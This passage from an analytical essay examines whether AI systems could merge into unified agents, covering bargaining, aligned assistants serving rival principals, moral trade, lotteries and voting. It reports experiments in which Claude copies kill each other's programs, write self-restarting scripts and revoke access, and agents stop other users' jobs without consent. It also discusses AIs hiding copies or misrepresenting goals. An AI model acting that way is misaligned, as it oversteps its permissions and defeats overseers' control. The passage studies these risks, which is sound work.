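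If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because Alice is 90% sure it will see red and Bob is 90% sure it will see green. No fixed weighting of their utilities produces this policy. The robot always gives the cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, always splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds.

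The efficient robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob. Alice then has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the process to settling a bet.

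Over many observations, a small difference in forecasting can give one party almost all the weight. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weight, and Alice typically assigns 60% probability to what happens next while Bob assigns 50%. Each observation multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.2, so she has about six times his weight after 10 observations and about 9,000 times after 50. Bob accepts these terms only because he expects to be the better forecaster.

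Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had evidence she lacked, she would change her beliefs, or offer him some control over the machine in exchange for what he knew. Critch leaves open how to stop people from misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating how well they could do without a deal.

Critch's result also shows a flaw in Dai's original proposal, which suggested that the merged AI should average the parties' probabilities as well as their utilities. An averaging robot that gave Alice and Bob equal weight would assign red and green equal probability, split the cake whatever its colour, and give each of them 20 instead of 27.

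In reply to Critch's result, Dai said that AIs would probably use decision procedures that survive merging, so that two agents of one kind could combine into a third of the same kind. Dai suspected, without having studied it closely, that updateless decision theory might already have this property. An agent following this theory chooses a complete plan from its original point of view and does not reconsider it as it learns more. Giving the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green is such a plan, and it maximises a fixed weighted sum if the robot judges it by each person's original beliefs.

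Others have made a similar point by treating differences in belief as differences in what people care about. Alice makes decisions about the cake like someone who thinks both colours are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if the cake is red. When beliefs are described this way, fixed weights are enough again. Different beliefs therefore do not prevent two AIs from acting as one, though they can mean that their successor ends up serving mostly one of them.

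### Learned goals and present-day model merging

The mathematics takes the utility functions as given. Ngo objected that an AI might behave as if it maximises utility while its goals are encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. The two AIs could then inspect every line of their successor's program without learning what it would try to do. If they could not build a successor that pursued a compromise between their goals, one might have to take charge and promise to consider the other's goals. Ngo doubted that the other would trust such a promise.

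Dai answered that the AIs would need to find the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and could then train or design a successor to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would not have to turn the goals into formulas, but they would probably still have to understand the networks to choose the weights, because the size of a network's output does not show how much one AI's gain should count against another's. An AI whose goals were too entangled with the rest of its network might lose out to similarly capable AIs that could separate their goals and merge.

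Dai also argued more generally that AI developers can explore many more designs for minds than biological evolution has, and that some of those minds should be much better than humans at coordinating. Competition would favour them. The researcher Matthew Barnett agreed that such minds would be easier to find, but doubted that cooperation always brings an advantage. In nature, a selfish organism can often benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that the argument concerned cooperation with some means of ensuring that both sides do their part. Building a joint successor would be one way to ensure this.

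Engineers already merge language models, usually by averaging the weights of versions fine-tuned from the same original. The merged model can combine the versions' skills. If two versions were trained on different rewards, changing their proportions in the average can also shift the merged model's behaviour from one towards the other. But the method depends on the common origin, because simply averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces one that works badly, even if they have the same design.

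Training a new model on a weighted sum of two reward signals does not require a common origin, and developers often train models on several rewards at once. The result resembles Dai's compromise successor, which suggests that producing such a successor may not be the hardest part. In all these cases, however, people choose the models and set the weights, and the models do not negotiate or give up resources. Tests of a merged model show how it behaves on the tested tasks, but an AI about to hand over everything it owns would need to know what its successor would do afterwards.

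### Bargaining, hidden copies and gradual change

When AIs merge, they make one large bargain instead of many small ones. In the paperclip example, the AIs have ten units of savings to divide. Dividing them equally would give the paperclip AI 77 units in total, while dividing them in proportion to what each AI brought would give it 80. Both rules are reasonable, but if each AI insists on the one it prefers, they may not merge.

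Dai thought that when people fail to cooperate, it is more often because they cannot enforce a deal than because they cannot agree on terms. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A a 90% chance of taking over B. But if A lost the roll, it could go to war anyway, which would raise B's total risk of being taken over to 99%, so B would have little reason to agree to the roll. Two AIs could avoid this problem by replacing themselves with a single successor that has the roll built in, since neither would remain to fight over the result.

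This example assumes that both sides know the odds. If each has secret weapons or plans, they may disagree about who would win, and each may exaggerate its strength to get better terms. An AI could also misrepresent what it wants. Ngo imagines one that demands more cake, saying it gets very angry without it. Even if this claim began as a lie, the AI could rewrite itself to make it true before the other AI inspected it.

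Dai suggested that the AIs could base the deal on each side's original goals, which they might reconstruct from training records. Ngo was doubtful, because a more intelligent AI would be better at hiding its own goals as well as at discovering another's. Dai then suggested that the AIs might develop ways to reveal their inner workings only if the other did the same. These proposals don't remove the problem of secrets, but the AIs would have to solve it only once to merge successfully.

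Ngo also argued that AIs might find cooperation harder than humans do because they can copy themselves. A person who breaks an agreement has a body that the police can find, but a program could hide copies of itself anywhere in the world. An AI could shut down publicly and leave a copy running elsewhere. At the joint construction site, the AIs could check what the successor was, but not what each of them had kept back. A copy with no resources would pose little danger to the successor, but one with hidden money or computers could betray it.

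Barnett argues that the ability to coordinate will increase gradually. Today's AIs cannot merge in Dai's sense, and Barnett expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. People could then see power becoming more concentrated and respond before the harm became extreme. Even very powerful AIs might lose less by trading under a common system of laws than by fighting everyone outside their group.

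This is a good reason to doubt that many different AIs will suddenly unite against humans, but a weaker reason to doubt that humans will slowly lose influence. An unaligned minority that kept its 1% of resources could merge decades later, once it had learned how, and be more efficient from then on. Gradual change helps humans only if they use the time to improve their coordination or stop the merger.

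### Why simple goals merge more easily

A paperclip AI can specify exactly what its successor should do, but few human groups can. Ngo considers companies a partial exception because they come close to having an explicit goal, maximising shareholder value, and can therefore combine through acquisitions. Royal marriages once joined countries, such as those that became Spain, partly because the rulers' interests were much simpler than their subjects' combined interests. Similarly, a dictator might agree to join a small council that controlled advanced AI, while a democracy would argue about whether its current leader should have such power.

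People could also write down a simple goal, but they might choose the wrong one. Suppose a group of people takes the staple AI's place in the earlier example. They will eventually choose one of two visions of the future, but for now they consider both equally likely. The value they get is the square root of the resources spent on the vision they finally choose. If they stay separate, they keep 18 units and can spend them all on that vision, for a value of about 4.24.

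If they merge now and give the two visions equal weight, half of their resources will go to the wrong one. The most they could get from the paperclip AI is 28 units, because it would not accept fewer than 72. Only 14 of those 28 units would go to the right vision, for a value of about 3.74. They would need 36 units to do as well as they could alone, so they would lose flexible influence by merging on these terms.

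Dai had noticed a limit of this kind in the original proposal. Some intelligent beings have goals other than maximising a quantity, such as answering philosophical questions, and the argument for merging might apply to them only after they had found those answers. Dai later worried that competition would not let them wait. If agents with explicit utility functions could merge into a winning coalition, humans and their aligned AIs might rewrite their own goals as utility functions to join it or defend themselves, before they understood what those goals should be. Ngo was more hopeful, arguing that since few agents want to simplify their goals, they all have a reason to agree not to compete in this way.

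Another reply to Dai is that human goals may not need much simplification. "Keep these people alive and give them their resources later" is a short instruction, even if what they eventually want is complicated. In the example, a successor that waited for the group's decision could spend all of its agreed share on the right vision. However, the AIs in the earlier examples could set their weights because they knew how much each of them valued a paperclip or a staple, and nobody can set weights this way for a goal that does not yet exist. The group would probably have to bargain for a fixed amount of resources instead. It would also need a way to decide later, which is the governance problem Christiano described. Corrigible assistants would be even harder to include in a binding merger.

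## Aligned assistants that serve people who disagree

Aligned assistants could work together without merging if their goals were compatible. According to Premise 4, their goals often won't be, because the assistants take on their principals' disagreements. An inherited disagreement is a conflict between two assistants that comes entirely from the people they serve. For example, if a landlord and a tenant each use the same model to negotiate the rent, both instances are aligned, but one aims for a higher rent and the other for a lower one.

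Better alignment does not reduce this conflict. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a loyal agent that deals with other people should protect its principal's private information, hold to the principal's position under pressure and refuse requests the principal has not authorised. An agent that does all this well will also hide how much its principal would pay, and hiding this makes traders miss worthwhile deals.

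### A shared fishery

Suppose two owners send boats to the same lake. If they make E trips in total, each trip earns A − E, because every trip leaves fewer fish for the others. A is 18 in a good season and 6 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If nobody can predict the season, each owner does best by making four trips. If each owner has an aligned assistant that predicts the season correctly, each makes six trips in a good season and two in a bad one. A single owner of the whole lake would make fewer trips in total. The table shows the average joint earnings.

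| | Two rival owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the season | 32 | 36 |
| Assistants predict the season | 40 | 45 |

The assistants raise earnings by a quarter, so the rivals earn more than a single owner did without forecasts. But rivalry still costs them a ninth of what they could earn together, the same share as before. With ten rival owners, it would cost about two thirds, with or without forecasts. Aligned assistants would therefore make the owners richer without helping them catch up with a united AI that had the same forecasts. A catch limit that the owners could enforce would remove the loss from rivalry.

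Faster negotiation has similar limits. Two assistants can settle a price in seconds, which saves time and fees, but if both bargain as hard as their principals would, they miss the same deals their principals would have missed.

Some conflicts come from mistakes about facts, and accurate assistants could end those. Suppose two people dispute $100,000, a trial would cost each of them $10,000, and each is 70% sure of winning. The plaintiff won't settle for less than $60,000, and the defendant won't pay more than $40,000. If their assistants convince both that the odds are even, both would prefer any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000 to a trial.

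### One agent each, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what groups lose when each person has a separate agent. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each agent served one user and could message the others. They also tested silent teams, whose agents could not send messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

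- In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI use that cannot cover all their jobs. In one scenario, four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens (small pieces of text) and the budget was 100 million.
- In the merge queue, four programmers each want a fix added to a shared program before a deadline, but the machines that test the fixes cannot check them all in time.
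- In the clinic, urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so the agents have to move routine patients and rebook them. Each team has 17 to 52 agents.
- In the personal assistant setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them makes a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

Separate agents produced worse group outcomes in all four settings. The table gives results for Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The figures for the other settings are shares of the best achievable value.

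| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Merge queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

In the personal assistant setting, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Silent teams rarely honoured it, and with the computing budget they achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, silent Opus 5 teams did better than teams that could exchange messages.

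Much of the loss seems to have little to do with rival interests. As computing groups grew from 4 users to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%, and an agent that never acts isn't competing on its user's behalf. In at least 94% of completed team runs in the personal assistant setting, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the message had reached that agent's context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those runs. In the clinic, some patients gave their details over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

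Some of the behaviour resembled conflict. In the computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group could score well even when its agents treated individual users poorly.

Each agent still served its own user under the fixes in the table. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on same-day bookings, to act on information from other callers and to finish booking before ending the call. For the personal assistants, they blocked an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 runs with this rule, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with about 46% when nothing was changed.

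The remedies for the other two settings are less relevant to people who truly disagree, because they supplied a common standard, which people lack according to premise 4. In the computing-budget setting, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to create the most value for the group. In the merge queue, they told every agent the release manager's order of priority. Colleagues may accept a manager's ranking, but rival countries have no such manager and would argue about who should be one.

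The experiment also lacks a team of separate agents that all serve the whole group, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from having different principals and how much from splitting the work. Splitting the work can do harm by itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job, and the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* behaved less safely than single agents even though their members shared an assignment. Paliskara and colleagues also used language models to help write the scenarios and to judge consent, and did not check those judgments against human ones.

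If one agent serves everyone, people's disagreements remain, because the agent has to decide whose instructions come first. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this with a benchmark called *Muses-Bench*, in which users have conflicting goals, private information and different levels of authority. No model scored above 64.8% at arranging meetings among several users. The tested models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but a more capable model would still need a rule for ranking its users.

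### Fights and truces between copies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much sharper conflict. The researchers told three instances of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Only one version could end up in use, and at first no instance knew about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts that restarted themselves after deletion, and revoked one another's access to the machines.

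Many of these fights ended in a truce. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese press report, Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, and the agents reached a truce in 98% of the runs with a model called Mythos 5. In one truce, the agents agreed to compare the three versions on measures on which the agent writing in Rust expected to win. The other two then gave up the tasks their users had set.

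These copies fought despite having identical weights and training, which supports premise 4. The truces complicate that support, because the agents gave way more easily than loyal representatives would. Assistants that give way easily will coordinate well, but the users whose tasks they drop may reasonably feel that nobody represented them. The researchers also chose the incompatible tasks and gave the agents unusually wide powers over the machines, so the experiment doesn't show how often such fights would happen in ordinary use.

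In other experiments, separate agents have made groups better off. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people bargaining in groups gained most when an AI negotiated for them. People who chose not to use the AI gained too, because they received better offers. However, researchers at VUB, a university in Brussels, found that although people contributed more to the common good when a configurable AI acted for them in a social dilemma, their groups were no more successful.

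Delegation also seems to preserve differences between people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially depending on who had delegated. But assistants that are too similar can hurt their users. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents reacted alike to a shared warning and so crowded onto one road. In mixed groups with a high share of agents, the agents took 80 minutes on average, compared with 44 for the humans. A united coalition could have avoided this crowding by assigning its members to different roads.

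### Could rival institutions' machines unite?

In 2021, Critch and Christiano debated whether people could lose control of the future even if AI systems mostly did what their principals asked. Critch imagined a "production web" of highly automated companies that trade with one another and need less and less from anyone else. At first, each company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep decisions in line with what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so each board cuts them back to keep up with competitors, even though every board would prefer that all the companies kept them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

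Critch described a similar process between two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares more about efficiency and power. This group makes A more productive, and B tolerates a similar group of its own to compete. Critch expected the parts of each culture that maximise production to cooperate so well with each other that they would overwhelm both cultures. He thought simple goals would be easier to bargain over than human values, and considered Dai's argument about unity an important part of the story.

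Christiano replied that the companies in this story do not share a goal, since each pursues its own profit. A company with a monopoly would charge the others as much as it profitably could to use its infrastructure. He saw no reason, for example, for American and Chinese widget manufacturers to share what they knew. An American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would weed out the generous firm. He asked for one concrete form of cooperation that would help such firms overwhelm the original cultures, and for a reason selection would favour it.

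Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that highly automated companies would be faster and more creative negotiators. The gain is real, as the earlier example of a manufacturer and a retailer showed, but any two firms that can write a suitable contract can have it, including firms that serve human owners faithfully, so the answer does not meet Christiano's request. Companies that each aim to maximise their own output are rivals. A shared goal of maximising the world's output would unite them, but a company that gave up its own profits for that goal would tend to lose to one that did not.

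Christiano also thought aligned assistants would help people escape the race. An aligned AI chief executive could warn its board where the race was heading, and aligned machines could help people negotiate treaties. In the meantime, the company could earn and invest as much as any other and still let its owners decide how to use the money. Another participant doubted that companies serve their owners even now, since a rising share price does not help a shareholder if the company is poisoning them.

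Critch replied that the boards would already have told their chief executives to move faster and consult them less. He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because tiny shortfalls can add up. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. Alignment would decay this way only if every shortfall compounded and nobody corrected any, but less frequent meetings would make correction less likely.

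Christiano's objection refutes the idea of a united opponent, because nothing in the story gives rival companies a common goal, but it doesn't refute Critch's example of the boards. Each chief executive follows its board's instructions, yet every board dislikes the overall result and none can improve it alone. The fishery has the same structure. In both cases, loyal assistants can't solve the problem without an agreement among their principals. Christiano and Critch still disagreed about how large this problem was. Christiano thought that preserving human values would be only a slight disadvantage, while Critch expected those who ignored them to gain a large advantage early on. Critch therefore wanted more researchers to work on bargaining between institutions, whereas Christiano thought that aligning one AI with one principal was the easiest way to make progress.

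### Corrigibility as an obstacle to merging

Aligned assistants would have another disadvantage if unaligned systems could merge. Dai warned that corrigibility could keep the assistants from doing the same. A corrigible AI has to let its principal shut down or change both the AI itself and any successor it helps to build, but each party to a merger wants a successor that the other party can't change later.

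Suppose a group of people with a corrigible assistant wants to merge its resources with those of the paperclip AI from the earlier example, and the two sides agree that 78 of the 100 units will go to paperclips. If the group can still change the successor AI, it could later take all 100 units for itself, so the paperclip AI will refuse to merge. If the group can't change the successor, the assistant has helped end its principals' control, which a corrigible AI is supposed to avoid.

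Two corrigible assistants would face the same difficulty if they had different principals. Suppose 100 people share a merged system, any of them can shut it down, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that someone shuts it down that year is about 63%. If all 100 must agree to any change, a single person can block a correction that everyone else considers urgent. A vote would avoid both extremes, but the group would need to agree on voting rules and accept the results, much as a government does.

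Keeping assistants separate does not automatically make them safer as a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents may lack properties that each member has, including corrigibility. Someone might be able to stop any one assistant while the others continue the joint project.

Dai's argument still allows corrigible assistants to join a merger, since an assistant can explain the terms and its principal can decide to give up control. The merger then depends on a human decision, which matters most if good opportunities pass before people can decide. Corrigible assistants can also trade and sign contracts. Copies that are all corrigible to one person have little need to merge, because they already serve the same principal.

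### One principal for every copy

The simplest way to unite aligned AI is to have every copy serve one person. "Do what my principal wants" then has the same meaning for every copy, so they can cooperate as closely as copies of an unaligned system with an impersonal goal. Even if the person doesn't yet know what they want in the long run, the copies can gather resources now and wait for instructions, which preserves flexible influence for that person but for no one else.

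In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai predicted that some countries might nationalise all productive resources and put them under the control of one AGI, which might answer to a supreme leader or to a small group that already works closely together. Dai expected such a country to outcompete others that refused to do the same, unless those others had some other advantage.

In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Shah worried mainly about stable authoritarian rule. He doubted that companies would gain this much power, because laws already stop them from growing too dominant. A powerful government seemed acceptable to him as long as voters kept control of it. They might lose control if, for example, AI propaganda were so effective that the government won every election however badly it governed.

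Dai thought the laws against large companies might not last. Countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies and huge bureaucracies waste resources, and a company run by copies of one AGI would waste much less. International competition could then favour large companies. Dai also suspected that existing law might allow monopolies in different industries to merge, since they don't compete with one another. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would still prevent it. Dai accepted that many voters also fear concentrated power and would continue to.

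Shah also questioned whether governments would act on the argument. They would have to think through the long-term effects of AI, consider this argument and be confident enough in it to reorganise their economies. Dai replied that more ordinary forces could have the same effect. Authoritarian governments already tend to centralise, some countries have only weak limits on large companies, and both leaders and voters want their country to have power and prestige. These forces make Dai's prediction plausible for some states but not all.

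In the coalition model, people outside a ruler's country can lose far more influence to the ruler than they would have lost to an unaligned AI if humans had stayed divided. Suppose a is 1.5, the AI has 1% of the world's resources and a single ruler controls a country with 25%. If the remaining 74% is divided equally among 200 groups, the ruler gets about 73% of the influence, the other groups get 26% and the AI gets 0.6%. If humans had instead divided all of their 99% equally among 200 groups, the AI would have got only 1.4%.

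A single ruler looks more attractive if humans are extremely divided. With a million equal groups and no ruler, the AI gets half of all influence. If a ruler controls 25% and the rest of humanity is split into a million groups, the AI's share falls below 1%, but the ruler gets almost 99% and everyone else shares about half a percent.

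## Pooling influence without agreeing on values

A group can act as one without a ruler if its members agree on how to gather influence and decide later what to use it for. Shareholders do something similar. A church and a casino owner can own shares in the same company because both want it to make money. Christiano suggests dividing what a coalition produces, drawing lots for it, or letting members vote on how anyone may use it. If such arrangements work as well as he expects, premise 5 is false.

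Aligned AI could help the members gather influence. They could jointly own a workforce of AI copies, rather than rely on separate assistants, and tell every copy to make the pool as large as possible. The copies would then share an impersonal goal even though their owners did not. The members would still need to agree on how to divide the pool and who may change the copies' instructions.

### Dividing the proceeds

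In the simplest arrangement, each member contributes resources, receives a proportional share of the proceeds, and then negotiates with the others over how to use the shares. If 100 people contribute one unit each and the pool grows tenfold, each gets back ten units, so someone who wants to build temples and someone who wants to protect forests both gain.

The members must be able to measure what each contributed and what the pool is worth at the end, and they need a way to make its managers pay out. Effort is hard to measure, unlike money and computer chips. A pool avoids the shirking that Holmstrom studied if its members contribute only capital and the AI workforce does the work. Theft remains tempting because a member who secretly diverts one unit from a pool of 100 equal members gains the whole unit and loses only a hundredth of a unit from their own share.

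Some kinds of influence are also hard to divide. A group can't split a good reputation among its members, and a pool that is valuable because of its size may lose that value when it breaks up. The members can instead keep the pool whole and divide only its income, as shareholders do with dividends, but then they must keep governing it together.

### Trading over what the shares are for

Once members have their shares, they may waste them working against each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two colleagues who each plan to donate $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. The donations would roughly cancel out. Both colleagues also support the charity Oxfam, so both would rather agree to send it the full $2,000. Without such a deal, two members with opposite aims could pool their resources, get back ten times as much, and then spend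 ten times as much opposing each other.

Ord calls a trade moral if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. The parties can be unevenly matched. If one colleague had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, and the remaining $9,000 would go to that colleague's campaign. They can also disagree about the facts. Even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the deal makes sense to both as long as each thinks a dollar for Oxfam is worth more than 25 cents for their own campaign.

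Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a process similar to equal division followed by negotiation, with moral theories in place of people. They consider someone who is torn between moral theories, and imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's money, proportional to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, and they sign a contract only if it makes both of them better off.

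If several contracts would benefit both sides, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains, a rule from the mathematician John Nash. Gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) therefore beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12). A side can't get a better contract by claiming to care ten times as much about everything, because every product becomes ten times larger and the same contract wins. It could still gain by pretending that it would be happier without a deal than it really would be, because the rule measures gains relative to having no deal.

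How much trade can achieve depends on what people want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people would be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People can also use the same resources to satisfy different values. Those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise.

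These gains shrink if both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. Each side then values every extra galaxy as much as the last, and no mixture is likely to please both much better than dividing the galaxies. People with similar-looking values may even have less to trade than people with different ones. For example, two believers who each want the universe to worship a different god have little to offer each other, but either might reach a good deal with someone who cares mostly about nature.

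Practical experience with moral trade is limited. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes, and thousands of people posted offers. A later site, Repledge, planned to let supporters of opposing parties send their matched donations to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could make a trade, apparently for legal reasons. Ord doubts that moral trade could produce gains as large as those from ordinary trade, partly because it requires more trust.

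### Lotteries for control of the pool

Instead of dividing the pool, members can draw lots for all of it, with each member's chance of winning equal to their share of the contributions. Some charitable donors have done this since 2017, with the winner deciding which charities should receive the common fund. Winning a large fund can justify weeks of research that a small donation rarely would. A draw in January 2023 had a prize of $2 million.

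Suppose 100 people each hold 1% of the resources and can pool them in a lottery whose winner gets everything. Each person values having all the resources at 1 and having none at 0. Someone whose valuation is linear, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good, values 1% at 0.01. A 1% chance of winning everything is also worth 0.01, so this person loses nothing in expectation by entering the lottery. Someone else might value resources by their square root, so that a hundred times as much is only ten times as good. This person values a guaranteed 1% at 0.1 but the lottery ticket at only 0.01.

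A lottery becomes more attractive if pooling multiplies the prize, as it might for the reasons given in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. The table shows the expected value to each kind of person, assuming losers get nothing from the winner's choices.

| Arrangement | Linear valuation | Square-root valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays separate | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Lottery, pooling adds nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
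| Lottery, pooling multiplies resources by 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Lottery, pooling multiplies resources by 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal division, pooling multiplies resources by 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The cautious person breaks even on the lottery only when pooling multiplies resources a hundredfold. In the coalition model, joining 100 equal groups multiplies them a hundredfold at a = 2 but only tenfold at a = 1.5. The cautious person might still stake a little. If even small stakes grew tenfold, the best stake would be about 9% of their holdings, for an improvement of about 4%. A coalition with both kinds of member could give the cautious members a fixed share and hold the lottery for the rest among the others.

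Equal division is at least as good as the lottery for everyone in the table, so a lottery makes sense only when dividing the pool would destroy much of its value. Ord describes a small case in which two people could achieve more by working on one project together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose each values working alone at 10, joint work on their own project at 16 and joint work on the other's at 8. Tossing a coin to choose the project then has an expected value of 12 for each of them, which is better than working alone. If the opportunity came up every week, they could take turns. Ord shows that a side payment usually works better than a coin toss. For example, the person whose project they choose could give some money to the other's favourite charity.

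A lottery also unites the pool more completely than division does. After the draw, every copy of the AI can serve the winner, so no conflict remains over how to run or use the pool. But one person then controls all of it. Forethought counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future reached through trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. Humans could match an unaligned AI that holds 1% of resources without concentrating power this much, by holding 99 separate lotteries, each for 1% of resources. With equal holdings, each person's chance of winning one would be about one in 80 million.

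### Waiting before the draw

Christiano also suggests postponing the lottery. People would gather resources together for years while they grew wiser, and would bargain over what to do with the universe before anyone knew who had won. Bargaining before the draw matters because everyone still has a reason to compromise. If two groups have equal chances and each sees no value in the other's plans, each expects half of what it wants. Both would prefer a compromise that gave each of them, for example, 80% of what it wants, but after the draw the winner would lose by accepting it.

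An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues has this structure. A flood has trapped ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the giraffes or all the canaries, or block neither shaft, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. One adviser counts all the animals equally, and another counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The first would save the canaries and the second the giraffes. If a coin toss decided whose advice to follow, the first adviser would expect a value of 15 and the second 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 18 and 9, so both would agree to it before the toss. (The paper's own table gives 16 and 8 for this option, which leads to the same agreement.)

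If the only choice is whether to do one thing, there may be no compromise, and the draw has to settle it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone who is 90% sure that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 10% sure that it is right. A lottery would have this person push the man one time in ten. One of the three colleagues finds randomising in such cases plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Members of a real coalition may be just as divided when a small minority wins the draw.

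Waiting has its own risks. Forethought compares people who reflect on their values to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Members who joined a pool because they wanted similar things could therefore disagree deeply by the time of the draw.

Bargains may also get harder as people grow richer. Today most people can satisfy their strongest wishes with limited resources, but once they have done so, they may care most about goals for which more is always better. This is a reason to settle some matters early, such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone. A deferred lottery also gives up the complete unity of an immediate one, because the members have to govern the pool until the draw.

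### Votes, vetoes and trusted parties

Philosophers have used an imaginary parliament to think about how people with different values could decide together. Bostrom (2009) proposed it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates debate and vote on what the person should do. Bostrom called it a kind of metaphor and did not think it exactly correct.

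*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a more detailed version in which the delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A group with 10% of the votes therefore has a 10% chance of getting its way, which gives the majority a reason to offer it something, whereas under ordinary majority rule a group with 51% of the votes can ignore everyone else.

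In their example, 100 delegates choose someone's dinner:

- 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, because the diner would enjoy it most.
- 30 also care about animals such as pigs and want the linguine with clams.
- 10 care about all animals, including clams, and want the lentil curry.
- 20 object only to pork, so they accept either of the other dishes.

The delegates who strongly object to pork or clams would bargain to keep those dishes from winning. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most likely settle on the curry, which nobody strongly objects to, although very few would choose it first.

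Newberry and Ord let the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes, so that an option hardly anyone supports can't win. This works because the delegates are imaginary. Real members would soon notice, so a real coalition has to either run the lottery and accept that an option with little support will occasionally win, or return to majority rule and lose much of the incentive to compromise.

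Voters also do better if they can consider several decisions together. For example, suppose two equal factions face two decisions, and each cares most about a different one, valuing a win there at 10 and a win on the other at 1. Tossing a coin for each decision gives each faction an expected value of 5.5, while trading votes lets each win the decision it cares about most and get 10. Considering every future decision at once would allow the most trades, but as Newberry and Ord point out, nobody could work through them all.

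Vetoes protect minorities more directly. A coalition could let members block certain uses of the pool, such as creating beings that suffer, no matter who had won the lottery or owned the share. But if any single member can block anything, the coalition may do very little. If each of 100 members independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, only about 13% of proposals would pass. If blocking a proposal took ten objections, almost all would pass, and ten members who shared a strong objection could still protect themselves.

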